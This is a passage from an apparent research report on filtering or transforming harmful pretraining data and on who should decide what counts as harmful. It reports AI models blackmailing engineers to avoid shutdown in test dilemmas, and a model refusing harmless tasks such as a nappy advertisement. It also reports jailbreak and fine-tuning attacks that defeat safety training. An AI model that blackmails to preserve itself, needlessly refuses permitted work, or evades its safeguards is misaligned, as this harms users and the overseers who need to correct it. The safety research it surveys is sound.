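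This ability to recombine safe material is a problem for the hypothesis that removing knowledge leaves a model with nothing to work from, but the results for different kinds of harm fit that hypothesis better. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the output closely followed the unsafe share of the training data, while the amount of hate and self-harm didn't. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but an image can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things.

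Filtering also lost some of its benefit after fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, entirely safe images. The model in the first row then produced unsafe images 25.3% of the time. That was still less often than the model with the highest unsafe share, but the gap had shrunk from 9.8 points to 6.9.

### What developers say about weapons-related data

OpenAI says it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (model card, quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss to be harmful and reported that they didn't reach its threshold for high capability. That is reassuring about these models, but it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

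At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues used a classifier to remove weapons-related text and trained models from scratch on the rest. They report that filtering cut the models' margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, with no loss of useful abilities. The absolute drop was small, from 33.7% accuracy to 30.8%. If chance was 25%, as on a test with four options, the margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that it had little knowledge to lose, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that does well on the test.

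Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open-weight models of genomes and proteins, also filtered their training data, leaving out data on many viruses.

Kyle O'Brien, the other lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies now trust filtering too much. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, because people can still train a model on the filtered material or include it in a prompt. He wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it when somebody supplies it.

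### What removal costs

Dangerous knowledge is often useful to the people who protect us from its misuse. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans for responding to biological attacks. An attacker or an official whose job is to fix the plans might ask it.

The medical experiments show how this might affect users. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models replied that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The answer was fluent but wrong, and somebody without medical training might believe it. Damage can also spread to related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones, and barely affected general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' finding that nothing was lost applies to subjects outside biology,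 so it doesn't rule out losses within biology.

A company that keeps its model's parameters private can reduce this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. This takes advantage of filtered models' ability to use information they are given. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The company could make the full model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, rather than starting from scratch.

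Anthropic is researching a third approach called GRAM, which might make such access controls harder to bypass, but it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model. The company warns that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them cleanly. Computer security is a plausible example, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program.

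None of this helps defenders who rely on open-weight models, because anything that restores the knowledge for them restores it for everyone. These defenders would have to supply the missing text themselves, which may be practical for a laboratory with a library of papers but is harder for a small health agency.

Filters that remove a subject more cleanly are also more useful to censors. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods used to remove dangerous material can also suppress facts, historical events or points of view. Keyword filters are enough to remove a particular event, and better language models are making it easier to remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filtered or manipulated a public dataset could also influence every model trained on it, without the developers knowing. China's standard for training data already requires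 filtering for political content.

### Does filtering matter less for larger models?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter". They took small random samples of Common Crawl, applied five standard filters, and trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

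Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text from a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens to work better than filtered text once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, and they extrapolated the figure from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

The filters in this study removed repetitive, non-English or otherwise low-quality text, and the researchers judged them by how well the model predicted ordinary writing. A safety filter, by contrast, is meant to make the model worse at something. The study is still relevant because, if large models can learn from almost any text, a developer who deletes thousands of harmless biology papers along with the dangerous ones loses more than small experiments suggest.

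So far, filtering has worked better on larger models. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. Restoring the protein models' performance also took more resources for larger models, though still very few.

The trend might not continue. None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford think that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. In a very large corpus, even a small fraction missed is a lot of text. If one token in a thousand in a corpus of 10 trillion were dangerous, and a filter caught 99% of them, the model would still train on 100 million dangerous tokens, about a third of what O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the knowledge. Those tokens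 would probably have less effect because they would be scattered through the corpus, but nobody has measured how much less for a model of that size.

Larger models are also better at using the information they find. An assistant that can search the web can explain a paper it hasn't memorised, and filtering its training data doesn't remove that paper from the search results. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then stop being enough as models improve.

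## Can harmful material be kept in a form that makes models safer?

Deleting a harmful document also removes anything useful in it, while keeping it unchanged trains the model to imitate it. Deletion followed by safety post-training is still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing or redacting sexual content and personal data before pretraining a language model, then training it separately on how to behave. Several research groups have tried alternatives, such as rewriting harmful text, turning it into a lesson, or labelling it so that the model can learn what is wrong with it.

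### One post under eight treatments

Suppose a web crawl picks up this post from a neighbourhood forum: "The foreigners who moved into Mill Street are all thieves. Lock your sheds. A few of us are going round on Saturday night to make them leave."

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Raw exposure | The post as written |
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Rewriting | A classroom text which reports that a resident called a whole group thieves and wanted to drive them out, and explains that this is prejudice and a threat |
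| Refusal | A dialogue in which somebody asks for help with writing such a post, and an assistant declines, explains why and offers to help report a theft instead |
| Moral lesson | A web article about why people blame newcomers for crime and what harm this does |
| Tagging | The post as written, with a warning marker inserted at random points |
| Reflection | The post as written, followed by a verdict that it is unsafe and a category such as violence |
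| Reading without imitation | The post as written, but without training the model to produce its words |

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes a way for models to learn from risky text without learning to produce it. The training program either skips the risky tokens when it adjusts the model's parameters or makes the model less likely to produce them, and it treats all other tokens normally. If a moderator's reply follows the Mill Street post, the model has to use the post to predict the reply, so it can learn what the post means without being trained to write one. Rathi and Radford used a similar technique on medical text, but they wanted to keep the model from learning the subject.

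Developers can also choose when to introduce the treated text. They might train on harmless pages first and add the refusals and lessons later.

The choice of treatment affects what the model can learn. Tagging and reflection preserve the original wording, so the model can still learn how people phrase threats, which would help with moderation. Rewriting keeps the facts but loses the phrasing. Replacing the text with a refusal or moral lesson may keep little more than the topic.

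### Adding the treatments one at a time

The most detailed experiment is by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and varied how they treated harmful web pages.

The team first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) using a written rubric. Two cheaper systems then scored the rest: a small classifier fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's scores, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that used the same rubric. Each page received the higher of its two scores because the team considered missing a harmful page worse than a false alarm.

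The team instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, teachers' scripts and similar formats for middle-school pupils. The model had to keep the core ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read out of context. The rewrites totaled more than 100 billion tokens. The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles.

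Every model received nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and then refused almost every harmful request. The team next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this tends to weaken safety training. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
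| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with tag-aware text generation | About 8% |

The team tagged harmful text by inserting a special warning token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. They then used the token to steer the model's output with a method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes. At each step, SafeBeam checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token after each candidate, and discards the half for which it is most likely. From the rest, it keeps the candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability.

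If four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 12%, 2% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most natural continuations. It compares candidates only with each other, so it keeps two of the four whether all are harmless or all are harmful. Anyone who downloads the model can also generate text without SafeBeam.

Tagging had to start in pretraining to work well. When the team added tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%.

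### What caused the improvement?

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% suggests that deletion can backfire. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained on no unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. But their filter was far stricter than most. Under the rubric, a page can score 1 for the word "damn" or a passing reference to alcohol, and this model trained on no such pages. The result is therefore weak evidence against a filter that removes only the worst material. The difference is also only five percentage points, apparently from one training run per condition.

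The later rows are easier to misread because each row adds a treatment to the previous ones. In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewriting, although they describe moral education as the largest gain. It might have done more if they had added it first, but they didn't test other orders.

It also isn't clear that the refusals and lessons had to come from harmful pages. The test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and these models were trained on refusals throughout pretraining. A developer could instead delete the harmful pages and generate similar dialogues from a list of prohibited requests, but the experiment doesn't test this alternative. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from training on refusals, not from keeping the harmful material in another form.

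General ability barely changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unchanged text and 42.9% with the rewrites, refusals and lessons. However, these models had little advanced knowledge to lose, since they scored 27% to 29% on the MMLU exam, where guessing would give 25%.

### Does it matter when the treatments begin?

Much of the same team studied timing in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They reused the treated text and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The models received the treatments from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all, and trained on safe pages until the treatments began.

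The best starting point depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best in both tests, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

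SafeBeam's advantage from an early start disappeared against automatically generated attack strings, which the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better. The best time to start therefore depends on which attacks matter most and whether the developer will use SafeBeam.

Models that started later also trained on less treated text, so the study varied amount as well as timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more treated text didn't consistently make a model safer, so amount alone can't explain the results. But amount and timing might both have effects that partly cancel out. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of treated tokens and change only when they appeared in training. The study repeated its measurements with ordinary generation five times, but it seems to have varied the generated answers, not the training runs. Retraining the models might change which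 starting point performs best.

### When safe text still teaches something harmful

Rewriting assumes that a model trained on safe text will learn safe things. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in an invented medical world, where they could decide exactly which statements were harmful.

In this world, made-up drugs lead to made-up outcomes. The statement "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless, because a patient may need to know about side effects. The reverse statement, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful, because it is what someone who wants to cause heart failure would look for. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on text about these drugs, then taught them to refuse questions with harmful answers.

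Deleting the harmful statements didn't work well. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model named a correct drug 31% of the time. After harmless fine-tuning, it did so 43% of the time. The model had learned from the permitted warnings which drugs were dangerous, and it could use that knowledge to answer the attacker.

Rewriting did worse, at 43% and 62%. The rewritten statements described the outcome as dangerous but apparently still linked it to the drug. This is a serious problem for rewriting dual-use knowledge. Maini and colleagues instructed their rewriting model to preserve information, which makes sense for a page about racism but not for one about making a pathogen more contagious, where the information is what the developer wants to remove.

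Deleting every mention of a harmful outcome brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%. Part of this drop was inevitable, since some of the permitted questions were about the side effects that the researchers had deleted. Real patients also ask about side effects, so the loss would matter outside the experiment.

### Training a model to check itself

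Li, Tang and colleagues proposed adding reflections instead. In the invented world, the reflections cut the two attack rates to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on permitted questions. They then tried the method on real web text, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of educational pages.

They split each page into pieces of up to about 100 words and followed each piece with a verdict from the smallest version of the Qwen3Guard guardrail. The verdict was either "safe" or "unsafe". Unsafe verdicts also included a category and an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop there. They added the same kind of verdict to the post-training examples.

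The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under attack. In the first attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The other two attacks add automatically generated strings to requests from two public test sets.

| Where the researchers added reflections | Answer started by attacker | Attack strings, DirectHarm4 | Attack strings, AdvBench |
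|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Reflections in pretraining alone gave no protection, and most of the improvement came from post-training. Compared with using reflections in post-training only, using them in both stages more than halved the success rate of the first attack. The share of unsafe answers the model recognised rose from 80% to 91%, while its precision fell from 98% to 95%. Earlier exposure also helped recognition in the 4chan experiment, but the model trained on reflections had explicit labels to learn from.

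A model that checks itself after each piece of text can still write something harmful before the check. In one published example, it began to answer a question about tax fraud and completed a sentence about finding minors online before stopping. Even a short piece of text could contain a dangerous instruction. More frequent checks seemed to help. In a test with smaller models, the first attack succeeded 21% of the time with checks every 100 words and 39% of the time with checks every 300.

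How well reflections work also depends on who controls the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can mix a few of its safety examples into their data and make every answer begin with a reflection. These two precautions cut the attack success rate from 21% to 0% after fine-tuning on maths, and from 80% to 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. People who download an open-weight model can leave out both precautions, so reflections don't solve the problem that *Deep Ignorance* tries to solve by removing knowledge.

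### Examples of good conduct for text about AI

The disputed material in *Alignment Pretraining* is text about misbehaving AI systems. Tice and colleagues found that models chose bad actions less often when their training data contained no text about AI. They also tried keeping that text and adding examples of AI systems behaving well.

They used language models to write millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and plot summaries. In each, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the acceptable action, often after considering the bad one. The bad idea stays in the training data, but with a reason for rejecting it, much as in the rewritten version of the Mill Street post. For some models, these documents made up about 1% of the text throughout base-model training. Other models received a tenth as much, in a short stage at the end. The table shows how often the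 models chose the bad action on the main set of questions.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Natural amount, good examples throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Filtered out, good examples throughout | 4% | 16% |
| Natural amount, good examples at the very end | 1% | 15% |
| Filtered out, good examples at the very end | 3% | 12% |

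Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. With those examples included, filtering made little difference after post-training. Filtering also had a drawback, because the blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The flagged midtraining documents included a report on a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast that spent much of its time advertising a networking course. Tice and colleagues say their blocklist probably isn't suitable for commercial training.

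Good examples were effective even when they came late in training, so developers who already have a base model can still use them. Documents about AI systems behaving badly did the most damage when they came late. The last things a base model trains on seem to have a large effect. But the effect of good examples added at the very end shrank from 44 points before post-training to 20 points afterwards.

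The results might partly reflect similarity between the documents and the test. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour for each of the main questions. Models did nearly as well on a second set of questions that had no matching documents. On that set, good examples throughout cut the rate of bad answers from 40% to 6% before post-training. The models therefore hadn't simply memorised the scenarios, but both sets covered the same kinds of risk in the same two-option format. Public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI companion helped much less. Either fiction is a poor way to teach this, or the documents have to resemble the test.

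Other kinds of training may achieve a similar result. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size that had not been trained on this set of documents. After post-training, the models chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time. Adding good examples also slightly reduced general ability, lowering average scores on standard tests by two to four points.

The benefit survived 728 million tokens of further harmless training on code and multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers and is now a large part of commercial post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews later work on documents added between pretraining and post-training, and the evidence is mixed. One study found that the effects survived reinforcement learning, but another found that they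 tended to disappear when a model was trained to reason, and found no clear benefit in realistic conversations.

### Anthropic's account of blackmail

Anthropic has applied the same idea to its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits earlier tests in which AI models facing invented dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic's remedy is to teach models the reasons for good behavior along with the rules.

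The experiments by Tice and colleagues support the remedy more strongly than the claim that stories about evil machines are the main cause of bad behavior. Removing nearly all text about AI from their models' training data lowered the rate of bad choices by only four percentage points after post-training, and we might expect a larger drop if that claim were true. However, their models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. A model that can read a company's emails and plan a blackmail attempt may draw on those stories in ways these questions don't measure.

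Anthropic trained two open 32-billion-parameter models on documents about a written specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples that followed it. Rates of misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither step alone reduced the rates nearly as much. Like the reflections, the documents seem to work best when post-training builds on them.

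### Do these models refuse too much?

Safer models are less useful if they also refuse harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* is inconsistent about whether this happens. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal and refers the reader to the results section, which reports no apparent loss. The caption to the chart in that section describes helpfulness as maintained or improved. The chart is based on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

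Li, Tang and colleagues later tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, on 300 ordinary requests. It answered 89% of them helpfully, compared with 94% for a standard model and 96% for the model with reflections. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, partly on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

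The released SafeLM model does seem to refuse too many harmless requests, but its pretraining text may not be the cause. SafeLM and the standard model had different post-training, and using many safety examples at that stage can also make a model refuse too much. The timing study is a fairer comparison because its models shared the same post-training recipe. Models that started the treatments earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary generation, but refused them slightly more often with SafeBeam. So the rewrites and refusals don't necessarily cause over-refusal.

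### Whose definition does the model learn?

All these treatments require a person or program to decide first what is harmful. The rubric in *Safety Pretraining* gives 2 points for brief mentions of political or religious beliefs. It gives 4 points to an example sentence that calls for overthrowing a corrupt government, which it labels extremist. Pages that mention politics can therefore go to the rewriting model, which adds warnings and explains the content to twelve-year-olds. These pages would probably include the essay from earlier in the report whose author wants the ruling party to lose power. The paper on virus transmission might score 0, since the rubric barely covers dual-use science.

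The scoring models also made mistakes. One version of Llama gave 4 points to an article about motorised sunglasses because it mistook a joke about the sun for a radiation hazard. A small Qwen model gave 3 points to a page of Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". Maini and colleagues rejected these models for a better one, but their final combination still overestimated the harm in many safe pages. They also proposed publishing a dataset's scores in a "Data Safety Report Card", which would at least make such patterns visible. A false alarm under this scheme may turn a harmless article into a cautious lesson about its subject, rather than delete it.

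Rewriting can also distort history. One of the pages was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It described the bodies of three Black victims and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the published part of the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that some people "did very hurtful things to others", because of racism and a lack of understanding. This excerpt leaves out the date, the city and the souvenirs. It also adds the trees, which the original caption doesn't mention and which are wrong, since the mob in Duluth used a light pole.

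The souvenirs are arguably the most important detail, because they show how openly people approved of the murders. A model could still learn about them from another page, but the same rubric and instructions apply to every web page, so other accounts may lose the same kind of detail. A developer could reduce this loss by keeping the original next to the rewrite, with a tag, but that would bring back the raw text that rewriting was supposed to replace.

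Reflections raise a similar problem. The verdicts in the experiment by Li, Tang and colleagues came from Qwen3Guard, which often flagged politically sensitive topics in the audit of web sentences. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to stop halfway through an answer about politics. Developers can replace a separate guardrail when they change their policy, but they would have to retrain a model that learned the old policy during pretraining.

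The methods work for other values too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents meant to instil compassion for animals. Many people would welcome that value, though some farmers might not. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could use such techniques to promote their own values, and leave open which values AI systems should have.

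A developer who deletes the Mill Street post only has to decide that it is harmful. Rewriting it also means deciding what a reader should conclude from it, which is easy for that post but not for the essay about the ruling party. One developer might add context to explain that citizens are entitled to criticise their government, while another might add context to warn against extremism. Users of the finished model could not tell which version it had trained on, or that the added context did not come from the essay's author.

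## Could open decisions replace a single definition of harm?

A developer that deletes, rewrites or labels harmful text needs a definition of harm, but people define it in conflicting ways. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people can hold "valid but conflicting" views of what is harmful, and give racist text as an example. They want developers to disclose their filtering decisions and answer for them through mandatory reporting and public oversight, rather than follow one prescribed definition.

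This idea takes up only a few sentences of a paper that is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The paper's detailed mechanisms mostly address those risks, and some are poorly suited to disputed content.

### Who would report what, and to whom?

AI developers and the vendors that sell them data would have to report through a secure online platform. They would submit their pretraining and post-training datasets and describe the data's sources and composition, their filtering techniques, and any significant changes in how they handle data. To spare smaller companies, the requirement would apply only above a monetary threshold for training a frontier model. The paper doesn't specify an amount, but it cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

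The paper says in one passage that a "third-party evaluator" would receive the data and in another that a "government auditor" would. The difference matters because a government auditor would learn which newspapers and forums every large developer trains on, while a private evaluator might depend on fees from the companies it checks. It is also unclear how the public would oversee anything, since the reports would be confidential and the paper doesn't describe a public version.

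Members of the public could take part as labellers, though. Volunteers would judge the safety of random pieces of data, and developers would train a classifier on their answers. The model for this is Galaxy Zoo, a project launched in 2007 in which volunteers sorted images of galaxies, and researchers later used the results to train software to do the same. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the problems of uneven quality and exposure to harmful content. A bigger problem is that two volunteers may both understand a racist joke and still disagree about it, whereas there is a right answer about a galaxy's shape. Someone would also have to choose the "specified criteria" that volunteers would work to.

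The mechanisms would come into force in three phases. In the first, authors would embed "canary tokens" (unique random strings) in pages with potentially dangerous information. A regulator would privately tell developers which strings to look for, and developers would leave out any page that contained one. This lets authors decide what a model shouldn't learn. It might suit a virology laboratory, but it won't catch racist abuse, because the people who post it won't mark it for removal. The second phase would add reporting and identity checks on companies that buy data. Mandatory filtering would follow in the third phase, and only "if necessary", so regulators would see how companies filter before telling them how to do it.

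### How a single definition comes back

Under mandatory filtering, government safety agencies would supply the "specific safety criteria", and auditors would check that developers had applied them properly. Criteria for harmful text are a definition of harm, and these would bind every developer above the threshold. If the third phase covered racist text, the proposal would create the kind of official definition it was meant to avoid. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a softer option, in which governments would partner with developers instead of imposing a mandate.

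They also suggest filtering with language models, partly because developers would then have "no need to define heuristics" for unsafe content. That moves the definition into the prompt. If the prompt says only "remove unsafe content", the filter depends on how the model's own developer trained it to treat safety. Even a detailed prompt doesn't settle the definition completely. The three models that Arnett and colleagues tried scored racist passages differently on the same written scale, so a developer who switches models can change what the filter removes without changing the prompt.

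The simplest fix is to limit official criteria to a small core. Developers have no choice about material that is illegal to possess. There is also a case for a common rule on weapons-related knowledge, because a single open-weight model trained on it could make it available even if every other developer filtered it out. The evidence on filtering also supports a small core. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can make safeguards more durable, but filtering out toxicity or niche scientific topics doesn't seem to. A government has weaker grounds for imposing a disputed definition of racism if the resulting filter is easy to undo. But if filters on niche topics don't last either, enforcing even a small official core could mean removing a good deal of ordinary biology from the training data.

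For everything else, an agency could require developers to disclose their decisions without dictating what they decide. A developer would have to state which definition of harm it used, who chose it, how much text it removed and who objected. A prompt would count as a definition, so the developer would publish it with the name and version of the model that applied it. Having separate bodies write and audit any official criteria would also help, since an agency has little reason to report that its own criteria work badly.

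The reporting rule also needs to cover deleted text. Hausenloy and colleagues want developers to disclose the datasets they train on. An auditor could search those datasets for harmful text that the filter missed, but couldn't find text that the filter wrongly deleted. Developers would also have to keep a random sample of the deleted text and hand it over.

### A corpus built by volunteers

BigScience, a year-long research project that began in 2021, is the best example of people outside a single company shaping pretraining data. More than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries took part. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project assembled 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, which it used to train a model called BLOOM.

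Participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text, partly at events with regional groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing web crawl, which they filtered with the help of native speakers of 13 languages. The speakers picked the cut-offs for their own language, using a visual tool that showed which documents each setting would remove. The filters removed 5.2% of the documents in Basque, 17.2% in English and 48.8% in Bengali. We can't tell from these figures whether the Bengali pages were worse or the Bengali cut-offs stricter. Most of the filters looked for things like repetition and machine-generated text, which are unrelated to harm.

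One filter did target a kind of harmful material, pornographic spam. The organisers asked native speakers to build a word list for each language, keeping only words that people always use in a sexual context. The speakers had to take out words with medical or everyday uses, all insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation. The filter then removed about 1% of documents in each language, those where listed words made up too large a share of the text. C4's word list removed far more, because a single match was enough to delete a page. The BigScience filter would be much less likely than C4's to delete a page about same-sex marriage, but it would also keep a racist pamphlet.

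Participation changed the data, but within limits. The organisers had already decided that the word filter should target pornography, and the native speakers worked out what that meant in their languages. Participants also couldn't supply text that didn't exist in digital form. Despite the work with Masakhane, the African languages in the Niger-Congo and Mande families came to only about 0.4 gigabytes. People who join a research project on language models are also not representative of the public.

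BigScience also found a compromise between secrecy and full publication. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes software that lets anyone search the corpus and comment on its sources, while researchers must apply for the full dataset.

### Public votes on a model's principles

AI companies have consulted more representative groups about how models should behave, but not about what they should learn from. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, irrelevant or hateful, so they applied their own definition of "hateful" before the public could vote on one.

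The team didn't simply pick the most popular statements. A program first sorted the participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and found two. It then gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group A) × P(agree with *s* | group B)

Group A was nearly twice as large as group B. Suppose 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement. About three-quarters of all participants then agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If 86% of each group agrees with a second statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would become a rule.

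*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto, but it protects only the groups that the program finds. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 people in this sample, too few to form a group of their own, even though they might be the people a racist post is about.

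About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in the rules Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The team then trained two models that differed only in which set of rules they followed. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other at maths and language. Both models had the same pretraining data, which the public did not influence.

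Participants also judged each statement separately, which left the model to deal with conflicts between them. Two of the organisers' example statements were that the AI should protect free speech even when confronted with offensive content, and that it shouldn't say racist or sexist things. A person can easily agree with both, but anyone designing a filter for racist text has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

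For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the proposals OpenAI didn't adopt concerned tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI's reasons included some that participants weren't asked to consider, such as the risk of mass manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that such an automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy" and that it never showed participants the final proposals.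 It has since released the criteria that participants wrote for judging answers, which other developers could use when writing a filter's prompt.

Deliberative polling asks people for their views, has them discuss the subject, and then asks again, whereas a survey records their first reactions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* reports the views of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on chatbots before and after discussion. The lab has since held a forum on AI agents with several companies and planned another for 2026. The same method would suit filtering, since few people have an opinion on it before they learn what filters delete.

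### Which method suits which decision?

Two other methods leave the decision to a narrower set of people. One gives extra weight to people from the group that a text is about. Suvarna and colleagues' classifier matched the group's own judgements slightly better when trained on its members' labels. The other leaves the decision to experts or regulators, who can act quickly and on a large scale. For example, O'Brien and colleagues built their biology filter without consulting the public.

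| Method | Who took part | What they decided | Did it change pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurençon and colleagues | Over 1,000 researchers, including native speakers | Sources, word lists and cut-offs | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 American adults | Rules for a chatbot | No, only later training |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of answers, which staff turned into proposals | No, only the published rules |
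| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | 1,545 people in four countries | Opinions on chatbots | No |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 828 American annotators | Labels for a classifier | No, but a filter could use the classifier |
| O'Brien and colleagues | A research team | Which biology text to remove | Yes |

Researchers had the most say over pretraining data, and people in the representative samples had none. This may be partly because companies can change a chatbot's rules at any time, while a change to the corpus takes effect only with the next training run.

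The methods could also be combined, with each used for different questions. Virologists are the right people to ask whether a paper would help somebody make a weapon, and members of a targeted group can judge better than outsiders whether a post demeans them. But neither has special authority to decide how much history or political argument a model should lose in exchange for less abuse. A representative panel that had time to look at examples could reasonably decide that.

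### A public record for one archive

Suppose a developer wants to train on an archive of 2 million posts from an old forum, many of them racist. The table shows what a public record of its decision might contain. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
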